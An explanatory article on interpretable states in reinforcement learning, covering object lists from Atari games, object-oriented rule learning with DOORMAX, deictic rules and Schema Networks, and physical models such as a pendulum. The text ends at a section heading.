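# Objects and physical models as interpretable states in reinforcement learning

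## What is an interpretable state, and why look to objects and physics for one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent receives information about its situation, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. Its state is the information it uses to choose the action and predict what follows. An agent that works from a game screen or a camera starts with pixels, which a neural network turns into other numbers that people cannot read. The entries of an interpretable state have meanings people know in advance, such as the height of a ball or the angle of a joint. Two families of methods supply such states. One describes the world as a list of objects with attributes (position, colour) and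 relations (distance, contact), and the other uses a physical model in which every variable stands for a known quantity.

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, which Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write as a tuple of five parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma \rangle$$

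Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\sum_{k} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now.

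$P$ is part of the environment, and the agent normally doesn't know it. Some agents learn a policy directly from experience, without a model of $P$. Others use a transition model, which approximates $P$, to predict what an action would do before taking it. A designer can supply this model or the agent can learn it, and a learned one is often called a "world model". Control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and they use costs instead of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

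A state is Markov if the next state depends only on the current state and action, so it must already contain any information from the past that affects what happens next. Even a perfectly readable state can fail this requirement if it leaves out some of that information.

### Reading a model versus explaining it afterwards

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois et al., 2021) distinguishes interpretability from explainability, two ideas that much of the literature conflates. It calls a model interpretable if a person can understand it by looking at the model itself. Explainability instead involves analyzing a trained model from outside, usually with a second tool. A common tool is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced a decision. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes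 these maps as limited because both the inputs and the decision process stay opaque.

In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) trained a network on the Atari game Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles, and looked for the stretches of play that most strongly activated each of the network's filters. Most filters in the first layer responded only to the paddle. Some in the second layer responded to a ball moving in a particular direction, and nearly all in the third tracked encounters between ball and paddle. These results are informative, but the researchers had to look at pictures and propose a meaning for each filter. In an object list, the meaning of each entry is set before training.

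Glanois and colleagues look for interpretability in the inputs, in the models of transitions and preferences (which include the reward function), and in the decision-making, meaning the policy or the value function that scores actions. They also borrow grades for how understandable a component is. A component is *simulatable* if a person could carry out its workings by hand, and *decomposable* if each of its parts (input, parameter, calculation) makes intuitive sense on its own. Simulatability is the stricter grade and depends on size, so a neural network with a handful of hidden units might be simulatable while a very deep decision tree isn't, even though trees are the textbook example of a readable model.

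Decomposability requires intelligible inputs, so even a short formula is not decomposable if its features are obscure. This is the best argument for starting with the state, because a readable rule explains very little when the reader cannot understand the quantities in it.

In the survey's table of transition models, Glanois and colleagues grade both object-oriented representations and physics engines (programs that compute how bodies move from their shapes, masses and the forces on them) as "decomposable". They grade graph neural networks, which pass learned messages between objects, as only "partial". These grades seem about right. An engineer can say what friction does in a physics engine and check its value, but nobody can simulate a pile of twenty tumbling blocks in their head. Glanois and colleagues concede that intelligibility depends on the observer, and they mostly take the point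 of view of the system's designer.

Researchers have paid more attention to interpretable policies than to interpretable states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 88 works on interpretable policies and 49 that explain a policy through a "human-readable MDP", a decision process with at least one part that people can understand. Thirteen of the 49 describe the world through objects and relations. Seven of those thirteen aimed for faster learning and better transfer to new situations, and their readability was a by-product of the representation.

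### From a game screen to twelve numbers

*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) gives the raw input for Pong, an Atari 2600 game, as a 210 × 160 image with three colour values per pixel, or 100,800 numbers per frame. The network that made the Atari benchmark famous, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the last four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels. That is still 28,224 numbers, and none of them has a fixed meaning in the game. Each number is the brightness of one spot on the screen, which may show the ball now and the background a moment later.

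The console's working memory holds a much smaller description of the game. It is only 128 bytes, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) note in *The Arcade Learning Environment* must hold the game's complete internal state. But these bytes can be hard to interpret. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, found that several games pack an object's orientation, its category and its offset from a reference point into a single byte. The memory was not easy for a learning algorithm to use either. The agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained on it did no better than the agents they trained on the screen.

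OCAtari is software that turns Atari games into object states. It lists each object with its category, position, size and colour, plus extra attributes where a game needs them. Pong has three moving objects. For their learning experiments Delfosse and colleagues gave the agent the horizontal and vertical position of each moving object in the last two frames, which for Pong comes to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 numbers. With invented values, and with $y$ counted downward from the top of the screen, such a state might look like this:

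| Object | $x$ now | $y$ now | $x$ before | $y$ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 80 | 100 | 78 | 101 |
| Agent's paddle | 140 | 96 | 140 | 92 |
| Opponent's paddle | 16 | 90 | 16 | 91 |

Anyone can tell that the ball is moving right and slightly upward, towards the agent, and that the agent's paddle is moving down.

The "before" columns are there because of the Markov demand. As long as the ball hits nothing and keeps its speed, its next position is the current one plus the last displacement:

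$$x_{t+1} = x_t + (x_t - x_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + (y_t - y_{t-1})$$

For the ball in the table, this gives (82, 99). If the previous position had been (82, 99) instead of (78, 101), the ball would be in the same place now, but the formula would give (78, 101) as its next position, heading for the opponent. A state with only current positions would be identical in both cases, so no policy could distinguish them.

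Hausknecht and Stone point out that one screen of the real game shows where the ball and paddles are, but not how fast the ball is moving or in which direction. Such a task is called "partially observable". The common solution is to stack frames, and they could not find a game among the 49 in a standard test set that was partially observable given the last four frames. Memory inside the network also works. Their recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, saw one frame at a time and still played well on a version of Pong in which each screen had an even chance of being blank. Both methods leave the velocity somewhere among the network's activations, whereas in the object list it is the difference between two columns.

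The designer partly decides how many numbers are enough. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that about five variables matter for playing Pong: the ball's position and velocity, and the height of the agent's own paddle. The twelve-number version also includes the paddles' horizontal positions, which never change, and the opponent's position. The same paper estimates that Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, needs 15 to 25 variables, and Space Invaders more than 40. *MotionJEPA* (2026) uses a simplified Pong with eight state variables, two of them the scores, and includes the ball's velocity directly.

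Even twelve numbers do not fully describe the state of the Atari version. Bellemare and colleagues found through simple experiments that fully predicting the agent's paddle requires knowing the last 18 actions, and that the paddle moves only on every other frame. An agent can play well without this detail, but a transition model restricted to the twelve numbers will get some paddle movements wrong, however well it is trained, because the state lacks the necessary information.

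OCAtari's object lists also leave out scenery such as walls and mazes, because OCAtari counts only small things that the agent can interact with as objects. This does little harm in Pong, where the boundaries never move and the agent can learn them. Delfosse and colleagues expect it to cause problems in Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent that receives only a list of ghosts and pellets has to work out the maze by itself.

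### Why objects

Part of the case for using objects comes from psychology. Delfosse and colleagues cite cognitive science research according to which people first pick out objects, then relate them to one another, and reason on that basis. If so, a list of objects is close to how a human inspector already thinks. The psychology doesn't settle whether such a list is also the best form for a machine.

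A more practical reason to use an object state is that it makes faults easier to locate. When a pixel-based agent plays badly, it is hard to tell which part failed. If an object extractor first produces an explicit list of objects and the policy acts on that list, a developer can check whether the extractor missed or mislabelled an object, or whether the list was right and the policy chose badly.

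Objects also belong to classes. In Freeway the player steers a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and Bellemare and colleagues observe that the many objects on the screen belong to only two classes, chicken and car. What an agent learns about one car hitting the chicken applies to every car. Object-oriented Markov decision processes use this by stating rules for classes instead of individual objects. The benefit depends on identifying objects correctly. Bellemare and colleagues tried an agent that detected object classes automatically, and it performed particularly poorly compared with their other methods. In the submarine game Seaquest, it grouped the fish together correctly but put the oxygen gauge and a life icon in the same class.

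### The same idea in physics

A pendulum shows what a physical model adds. Take a weight of mass $m$ at the end of a light rod of length $L$, with a motor at the pivot that can apply a torque $u$. The state is two numbers, the angle $\theta$ from the vertical and the angular velocity $\omega$. Leaving friction aside, the motion follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega, \qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta + \frac{u}{mL^2}$$

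where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The angle alone is not enough, for the same reason as in Pong. With a one-metre rod, an angle of 0.1 radians and no torque, a pendulum at rest will be at roughly 0.099 radians a twentieth of a second later. If it was swinging outward at 1 radian per second, it will be near 0.149.

Unlike angle and velocity, length and mass are physical parameters. They stay fixed while the state changes, and they belong to the transition model. Someone who doubts the model can check its length parameter by measuring the rod. One can also predict how a rod twice as long would behave by changing that one number, without collecting new data. A network trained only on recordings of the one-metre pendulum has no such parameter to change.

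Without torque, the term containing $m$ in the equation vanishes, so recordings of free swings carry information about the length but not about the mass. A program that estimated both from such recordings would still report a clearly labelled but worthless value for the mass.

### Readable inputs, dynamics and decisions

The Pong list gives readable inputs, but it doesn't describe how the ball leaves a paddle. If a designer uses a neural network to predict that, people can read what goes in and what comes out but not the step between. The pendulum equation makes that step readable too. The two approaches overlap in practice, since a physics engine keeps its own list of bodies with positions and velocities. Unlike a list alone, the engine also has rules of motion that people can inspect.

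Neither objects nor physical models make the policy readable. In the OCAtari experiments, the object positions went into a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. With twelve inputs and one output for each of Pong's six actions, this network has 5,382 adjustable numbers. That is tiny by current standards, but nobody could tell from reading those numbers why the paddle moved up. The same is true of a policy network trained in a perfect pendulum simulator. In their paper on concept bottlenecks (layers that force every decision to pass through named concepts), Delfosse and colleagues therefore convert the network that selects actions into a decision tree to keep the last step understandable.

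The reverse combination also exists. Glanois and colleagues classify one system as having a simulatable reward model and simulatable decision-making on top of an uninterpretable input model. Calling an agent "interpretable" is therefore not very informative unless we specify which part is interpretable.

A readable state is useful even when the policy is opaque, because it makes experiments on the policy easy. For example, we can move the ball ten pixels down in both of its $y$ columns in the table above, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the policy chooses a different action. With pixels, we would have to repaint several frames, and a change in the action could then come from either the ball's new position or a flaw in the repainting.

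## How can an agent learn readable rules about objects?

A transition model for object states can consist of readable rules, such as "a taxi that drives north into a wall stays where it is". People can write such rules by hand. Learning them from experience is harder for an agent, because many facts are true at any moment and the agent must work out which ones mattered for the change it observed.

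Early work on learning readable rules borrowed from logic. Around 2001, Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens introduced relational reinforcement learning, using an agent that stacked blocks. The agent described each situation through facts such as "block a is on block b" and learned a tree of yes-or-no tests that estimated how good an action was. The tests used variables in place of block names, so the same tree worked for a different number of blocks. But the tree did not describe how the blocks behave. In 2003, Carlos Guestrin and colleagues proposed relational Markov decision processes, in which objects belong to classes and all members of a class follow the same transition rules. They used the idea for planning, where the agent has the rules from the start.

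### Classes, relations and effects

In *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008) made the agent learn the rules. They call their framework the object-oriented Markov decision process (OO-MDP) and explain it with Taxi, a small standard problem. A taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked squares and drop the passenger off at another. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick up, or drop off, and walls block some moves.

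A class is a kind of object with a fixed set of attributes. Taxi has four classes: taxi, passenger, destination and wall. The first three have coordinates $x$ and $y$, and a wall has a position. The passenger also has a true-or-false attribute for whether they are in the taxi. The 5 × 5 grid contains one taxi, one passenger, one destination and 26 walls, and the state is the list of all their attribute values.

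A relation is a true-or-false function of two objects. Taxi needs five. Four of them, one for each direction, test whether the second object is exactly one cell north, south, east or west of the first. The fifth, "on", tests whether both have the same coordinates. An effect is a single operation on a single attribute, either arithmetic (add 1 to the taxi's $x$) or an assignment (set the taxi's $x$ to 3). Diuk and colleagues use "term" to mean a relation, a particular attribute value, or any other true-or-false test the designer adds. A condition specifies which terms must be true and which must be false for an action to produce an effect.

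Together these parts make a rule:

$$\text{North:}\quad \neg\,\text{touch}_N(\text{taxi}, \text{wall}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{taxi}.y \leftarrow \text{taxi}.y + 1$$

The rule that walls block movement applies to every wall on the grid. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a blocked move is a fact about one location, so the agent has to bump into each wall separately to learn that it can't pass.

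### Learning from two drives east

The learning algorithm is called DOORMAX, short for Deterministic Object-Oriented Rmax. It writes the situation before each action as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per term. Diuk and colleagues follow a taxi that has the passenger aboard and drives east along the top row:

| Term | Taxi at (2, 4) | Taxi at (3, 4) | Taxi at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
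| Wall to the north | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall to the south | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall to the east | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wall to the west | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi on passenger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi on destination | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Passenger in taxi | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reading down the columns gives `1001001`, `1000001` and `1010011`. The passenger's coordinates presumably don't follow the taxi during a ride, which would explain why the fifth row doesn't put a riding passenger at the taxi's position. Even in a problem this small, a reader needs a term's definition as well as its name.

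The first drive takes the taxi from $x = 2$ to $x = 3$. Either "add 1" or "set to 3" would explain this change, so DOORMAX stores both with the condition `1001001`. The second drive, from $x = 3$ to $x = 4$, fits "add 1" and "set to 4". "Add 1" now has two conditions, which DOORMAX combines digit by digit with an operation written ⊕. The operation keeps digits that agree and replaces those that differ with a star, which means "either" and remains in all later combinations.

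`1001001 ⊕ 1000001 = 100*001`

The fourth digit indicates whether there is a wall to the west. The taxi moved one cell east both with a wall there and without one, so a wall to the west does not matter when driving east.

After two drives, the rule is still far too narrow because it requires a wall to the north and a passenger aboard. If the taxi later drives east while empty across an open part of the grid, where its string is `0000000`, the condition becomes `*00*00*`. After enough varied drives, it becomes `**0****`, meaning "no wall to the east", which is the correct rule. DOORMAX starts with the most specific condition and drops a term only when it has observed the same effect with both values of that term.

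DOORMAX eventually rejects assignment ("set to") as the type of effect that East has on the taxi's $x$. This happens when the taxi drives east from two different columns under the same condition string, because one condition would then have to produce both "set to 3" and "set to 4". It also happens if the number of different assignments exceeds a fixed limit.

### Failures and unknowns

If the taxi tries to go north from any of the three squares in the table, it hits the wall and nothing changes. DOORMAX stores the three strings as separate failure conditions for North, because a merged condition could also match states where an action succeeds. For example, dropping off fails at the destination if the taxi is empty, and it fails elsewhere if the passenger is aboard. Merging those two failures would put stars in both positions of the string, which would also match a successful drop-off.

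To predict what an action will do, DOORMAX first checks whether the current string matches a known failure. If it does, DOORMAX predicts no change. Otherwise, for each attribute, it collects every stored effect whose condition matches the string and applies them. If it finds no matching effect, or finds two that contradict each other, it returns ⊥, meaning "I don't know".

The answer ⊥ comes from a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), which requires every prediction to be accurate but allows the learner to decline to predict. ⊥ also drives exploration. When the agent plans, it assumes that any action with an unknown result leads to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward. The agent therefore tries unfamiliar actions, and each trial either confirms the high reward or replaces the assumption with a rule. ⊥ also shows anyone inspecting the model which situations the agent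 has no prediction for.

### What the guarantee covers

Diuk and colleagues prove that DOORMAX learns efficiently if the environment is deterministic and several other assumptions hold. Each action may change each attribute through only one type of effect, with at most $k$ different effects of that type. Each effect may have only one condition, and no condition may contain another. The values before and after an action must uniquely determine the effect of each type. The designer must also supply every term in the true conditions.

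Let $n$ be the number of terms. For one action, one attribute and one type of effect, the number of "I don't know" answers that end in an observed effect is $O(nk + k + 1)$. The proof counts the ways in which such an observation can change the model:

- The effect is new. This can happen at most $k$ times.
- The effect is new but the model already has $k$ of them. DOORMAX then discards this type of effect, which can happen only once.
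- The effect is familiar, but its stored condition does not match the current string. At least one digit then turns into a star. A condition has $n$ digits and there are at most $k$ conditions, so this can happen at most $nk$ times.

In Taxi, $n = 7$ and driving east has a single effect on $x$, so $k = 1$ and the bound is 7 + 1 + 1 = 9. With $h$ possible types of effect, the bound becomes $h(nk + k + 1) + (h - 1)$, which is 19 for the two types in Taxi. Neither bound depends on the size of the grid.

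The count leaves out failures, which is a serious omission. If a lock opens only under one exact combination of 20 terms, the agent could fail more than a million times before it sees the lock open, and DOORMAX would store every failure separately. Diuk and colleagues acknowledge that the number of failures can be exponential in the worst case. They point to another algorithm, SLF-Rmax, whose guarantee covers this case when conditions involve only a few terms, but they expect DOORMAX to be much faster in many practical problems.

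The assumption of one condition per effect also excludes some ordinary situations, such as a door that opens if the player holds a key or stands on a switch. After one success with only the key (`10`) and one with only the switch (`01`), DOORMAX would combine them into `**` and wrongly predict that the door always opens, when it should return "I don't know".

### Results on Taxi and Pitfall

For comparison, Diuk and colleagues used Factored-Rmax, which explores in the same optimistic way but describes the state through separate variables, such as the taxi's two coordinates. They told it in advance which variables influence which. After every episode, they tested each agent from six fixed starting situations and counted the steps it needed before its policy was optimal in all six. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

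| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 500 | 7,200 | 14.40 |
| Factored-Rmax, steps | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 |
| DOORMAX, steps | 529 | 821 | 1.55 |
| Factored-Rmax, time per step | 43.59 ms | 306.71 ms | 7.03 |
| DOORMAX, time per step | 13.88 ms | 293.72 ms | 21.16 |

On the larger grid, DOORMAX needed about a twenty-fourth as much experience as Factored-Rmax. Its computing time per step grew faster than Factored-Rmax's, because even with compact rules the agent must plan over all 7,200 states. Still, multiplying the number of steps by the time per step gives about four minutes for DOORMAX and over an hour and a half for Factored-Rmax.

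The gap comes mostly from the walls. They make the result of driving east depend on both coordinates, so Factored-Rmax has to learn it separately for each of the 25 or 100 locations. DOORMAX has a term that indicates at every location whether a wall is in the way. This makes the comparison somewhat unequal as a test of two algorithms, but it is fair for comparing representations, which was the researchers' aim. The table shows how much a few well-chosen relations can reduce the experience an agent needs.

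They also tried the Atari game Pitfall, released in 1982, in which a man crosses a series of screens full of obstacles. They ran the real game in an emulator and used a simple object extractor that grouped pixels by colour. The first screen has six classes (man, hole, ladder, log, wall and tree), each with a position and a size, and the man also has a direction. The relations from Taxi were not enough to capture how the man gets on and off ladders, so the designers had to add diagonal contact, such as "touching to the north-east".

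DOORMAX found the best way across the first screen after 494 actions, or 4,810 game frames, in a single run. After a restart the man crossed in 94 actions, which is optimal. Some of the learned rules were:

| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Walk right | Facing left | Face right, $x$ + 8 |
| Walk right | Touching a wall to the east | None |
| Jump right | Facing right | $x$ + 214 |
| Up | On a ladder | $y$ + 8 |

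Someone who has never seen the program can criticize these rules. The jump rule, for instance, does not account for walls, and a man standing just in front of one would probably not travel 214 units. The rule was good enough for the route the agent took. The experiment covers one screen with a fixed starting point and no randomness, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work on the rest of the game.

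The 2008 algorithm has no guarantee for environments that involve chance. Carlos Diuk's doctoral thesis (Diuk Wasser, *An object-oriented representation for efficient reinforcement learning*) extended the work to these environments, again with polynomial bounds on the experience required. A later variant by other researchers replaced the rules with a physics engine.

### Which passenger, which box?

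The terms in Taxi refer to classes, so "taxi on passenger" is true if the taxi is on any passenger. This works when there is only one passenger. With two, a rule that ends in "the passenger is now in the taxi" does not specify which of them got in.

The problem is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse. A box cannot move east if there is a wall directly east of it. Suppose the worker stands just west of box A, which has free space to its east, while box B, elsewhere, has a wall directly to its east. The terms "worker touches a box to the east" and "a box touches a wall to the east" are both true. They would also both be true if box A had the wall to its east. The two situations have the same string but different outcomes, so no condition built from these terms can predict both outcomes correctly.

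Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with deictic rules, which describe everything in relation to one central object. "Deictic" means "pointing", as in "the book that I am holding". In Sokoban, a deictic rule might be that *this* box moves east if the worker is directly west of *it* and nothing is directly east of *it*. The agent applies the rule to each box in turn, however many there are. Marom and Rosman prove efficient learning bounds for their version too, and it can handle a broader range of tasks than the original.

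They tested whether the learned rules allowed zero-shot transfer, meaning use in a new task without further training. According to the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), the transition rules learned in Taxi carried over to different numbers of passengers, and those learned on a small Sokoban grid carried over to a larger one. One reviewer called the Sokoban result impressive but pointed out that the paper did not show how well an agent performed when it planned with the transferred rules. This omission matters because a large Sokoban puzzle can be hard to solve even with correct rules.

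Another reviewer placed deictic rules between plain true-or-false rules and full first-order logic. Rules made of plain true-or-false terms are easy to learn but stop working when the number of objects changes. Full first-order logic, with statements about "every box" or "some box such that...", handles any number of objects but is much harder to learn. Deictic rules have some of this generality and are easier to learn than full first-order logic.

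Pointing does not always help, however. *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (2013) compared a deictic description with a complete list of facts about named objects. The researchers expected the deictic description to ease the list's severe scaling problems, but it did not work very well. They used pointing to change what the agent could observe, while Marom and Rosman assume that the agent observes everything and use pointing only to state the rules.

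The designer provides the relevant relations in those rules. *Learning Sparse Relational Transition Models* (Xia et al., 2018) lets the agent learn which references it needs, such as "the object on top of the object I am pushing". A neural network then predicts the properties of the objects that the references pick out. In a simulation of a robot pushing stacks of objects on a cluttered table, this method needed less data than a single network for the whole scene. People can read which objects affect which, but not how, because a neural network makes the final prediction.

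### Schema Networks

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, dealt with the problem of the door that opens for two different reasons. Their rules, called schemas, each combine a few preconditions, possibly including an action, and predict either an attribute of one object at the next step or a reward. All variables are binary, so a position becomes a set of yes-or-no variables, one for each possible place. Within a schema the preconditions combine through AND. Different schemas that predict the same thing combine through OR:

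$$\text{AND}(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(v_i = 1), \qquad \text{OR}(v_1, \dots, v_n) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - P(v_i = 1)\bigr)$$

The door would get one schema for the key and another for the switch. If either schema is active, a factor in the OR product is zero and the door opens. Another variable keeps an object in place when no schema predicts that it will move.

A schema is a template, like a rule about classes. The system copies it for every suitable combination of objects and every time step in a short window. It then joins the copies into a factor graph, a network in which each link defines how a few variables constrain one another.

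Kansky and colleagues learn a small set of schemas from recorded experience by minimizing the prediction error plus a penalty for each precondition. Finding the best set is intractable for all but tiny environments, so their algorithm is greedy. It searches for a schema that explains some of the observed events without false alarms, sets those events aside, and repeats the search on the rest. It can therefore learn separate schemas for two causes of the same event, whereas DOORMAX would merge them. Because no false alarms are allowed, the data must not contain contradictions, so the researchers removed any before training.

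The factor graph also lets the agent plan backward from a reward. A quick forward pass first marks which rewards might be reachable within the window. This pass sometimes marks rewards that are unreachable. For example, if an object could move to A or B, it may mark a reward that requires the object to be in both places at once. The agent then picks the earliest positive reward, fixes that reward's variable to "true", and searches back through the schemas for a sequence of actions that produces it. If there is none, it tries the next reward. Once it has a plan, it repeats the procedure to avoid as many negative rewards as it can.

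The researchers trained Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of a miniature version of Breakout, then tested them on other layouts without more training. They compared them mainly with A3C, a neural network method that learns a policy without a transition model, and trained it on 200,000 frames of the standard game. One version of A3C received only the image, while another also received labels marking which pixels belonged to bricks, walls, the ball and each part of the paddle. The table gives average scores per episode with standard deviations.

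| Variation | A3C, image only | A3C, image and labels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Target that jumps to random places | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling three balls, no bricks | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

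Schema Networks scored 36.33 on the standard game, so moving the paddle did not hurt their performance. The A3C figures come from the best two of five training runs, which makes the gap more convincing. Kansky and colleagues also tried Progressive Networks, which carry over what a neural network learned on earlier tasks. These needed much more training to adapt to the wall in the middle, while Schema Networks had nothing new to learn because the ball bounces the same way as before.

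Kansky and colleagues suggest that giving object information to methods like A3C can improve training and generalization, but their table supports this only weakly. Object labels clearly helped in juggling, made no difference with the random target, and came with a slightly lower score when there was a wall. Labelled objects alone did not produce the advantage of Schema Networks, so most of it must come from having a transition model and planning with it.

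In another experiment, a brick's colour determined whether hitting it gained or lost a point. The bad bricks were in random positions during training and filled one half of the wall in the test. Schema Networks averaged 5.77 ± 4.30, compared with 1.55 ± 6.41 for A3C with labels and −3.80 ± 7.55 for A3C without labels. The spread is wide compared with the difference between the top two averages, but the order is what one would expect if Schema Networks had learned that colour causes the reward.

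The researchers also argue that separate schemas for separate causes make prediction errors easier to trace. That seems right in principle, but their Breakout rules would be hard to read. They treated every pixel of every object as a separate object, with 53 possible part labels, 30 of them for the paddle. A rule about "part 17 of the paddle" is precise, but a reader would need to combine many such rules to see that a ball bounces off a paddle.

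### Who writes the vocabulary?

In all the Taxi, Pitfall and Breakout experiments above, people chose the objects and attributes, and in Taxi and Pitfall they also chose the relations. One could object that the designers had already done the hard part. A reviewer of Marom and Rosman's paper wrote that OO-MDPs need "far too much prior domain knowledge" and do not fail gracefully when an environment departs from their assumptions.

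Taxi illustrates the second complaint. Suppose its designer forgets the term for a wall to the east. An empty taxi in the middle of the grid then has the same string on an open square as on a square with a wall to its east. If the taxi first tries East at the wall, DOORMAX records that string as a failure and from then on predicts that East does nothing on any square with that string. The model is still readable but wrong about most of the grid, and a later success would not correct the prediction because DOORMAX checks failures before anything else.

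Adding every term one can think of is not safe either. The bound on observed effects grows in proportion to the number of terms, but the number of possible failure strings doubles with each added term, from 128 with seven terms to about a billion with 30.

When people choose the vocabulary in advance, an agent can learn rules written in it from a few hundred steps. This works well for a warehouse or a board game, where someone can list the relevant relations in an afternoon, but poorly where nobody knows which relations matter. Language models can now draft rules as program code, which reduces the labour, but the vocabulary may still be wrong.

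Hershkowitz, MacGlashan and Tellex (2015), in *Learning Propositional Functions for Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of the vocabulary an agent could learn. They kept the hand-written classes and attributes but replaced the relations with raw comparisons for each pair of attributes, such as the smallest difference between the taxi's $y$ and the $y$ of any wall. For each combination of an action and an effect, the agent recorded the situations in which the effect had and hadn't occurred, and trained a decision tree to tell them apart. The tree became the rule's condition.

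On the classic Taxi problem, this version of DOORMAX settled on a policy after about 350 actions. The original, which used relations written by an expert, needed about 260, and plain Rmax, which treats every state separately, needed about 4,500. Most of the reduction in actions therefore didn't depend on hand-written relations, at least in a problem whose attributes were already the right ones.

Hershkowitz and colleagues also compared the learned conditions with the expert's on random grids between 5 and 30 cells wide. After 10,000 observations, the trees for walls to the north and south were almost perfect. The researchers attributed this to the grids having horizontal walls only at the edges. The trees for east and west made more errors, possibly because the agent computes the smallest difference in each coordinate separately, so the wall nearest in one coordinate may not be the wall nearest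 in the other. The same problem arises in Sokoban. The learned conditions had no names, so the researchers had to work out by hand which tree corresponded to "wall to the north" before they could make the comparison.

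## Where do the objects come from when the agent sees only pixels?

Most of the rule learners described above received a list of objects. An agent that sees only a screen or a camera image needs an object extractor to produce that list. The four main sources of objects differ in what they need and in how much of their output a person can read.

| Source | What it needs | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
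| A simulator's memory or code | Access to the program, and someone to decode it | Named objects with named attributes |
| Templates, detectors and segmentation models | Pictures, labels or words for the objects | Usually a name, a position and an outline |
| Motion | Video in which the important objects move | An outline and a displacement, but no name |
| Slots | Images only | An outline, plus a vector whose entries have no names |

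### Reading the game's memory

The main method in *OCAtari* computes the object list from the console's memory rather than the screen. Somebody first has to work out what the bytes mean. To do this, Delfosse and colleagues had people, random agents and trained agents play each game while a second method located the objects on the screen. They then looked for correlations between the objects' positions and each byte. They also changed single bytes and watched what moved on the screen.

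The second method filters the screen by colour and uses knowledge of where objects can appear. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores, but the scores never appear inside the playing field. At publication, the memory method covered 44 games and the screen method 46, but the memory method was about 50 times faster.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the two methods over 500 frames per agent and game, and counted an object as correct if both placed its centre within 5 pixels of the same point. The F1 score combines precision (the share of listed objects that are really there) with recall (the share of real objects that are listed). The memory method averaged 93.9 out of 100 over seven games. SPOC and SPACE, two neural methods that learn to find objects without labels, averaged 77.3 and 31.5.

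The 93.9 measures agreement between two hand-built methods, and some of the disagreements aren't mistakes. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, so the memory method lists ghosts that aren't visible on the screen. An agent that receives this list knows slightly more than a player who looks at the screen. The 5-pixel tolerance is also loose if the agent needs velocities. In the invented Pong state earlier, the ball moved two pixels between frames, so two detections within that tolerance could easily show it moving the wrong way.

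Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoided the decoding in *JAXtari* by rewriting more than 45 Atari games by hand in JAX, a library for running numerical code on graphics processors. Each game's state consists of named variables, such as the ball's velocity, which the agent can receive directly. A filter passes on only the objects on the screen and withholds internal variables such as respawn counters. On one graphics processor, an agent can complete 100 million training steps in under 17 minutes with object states, or in under an hour with pixels.

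JAXtari's games are close copies of the originals. To check them, the researchers had one language model compile a specification of each game from manuals and documentation, and a second compare the code with it. People then played the copy and the original side by side. In the 15 games they tested, agents trained on pixels had similar learning curves in both versions. Small differences in timing or collisions may remain, and the researchers warn that a policy trained in one version may fail in the other. JAXtari also covers only part of the usual set of 57 games.

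### Objects that people have named

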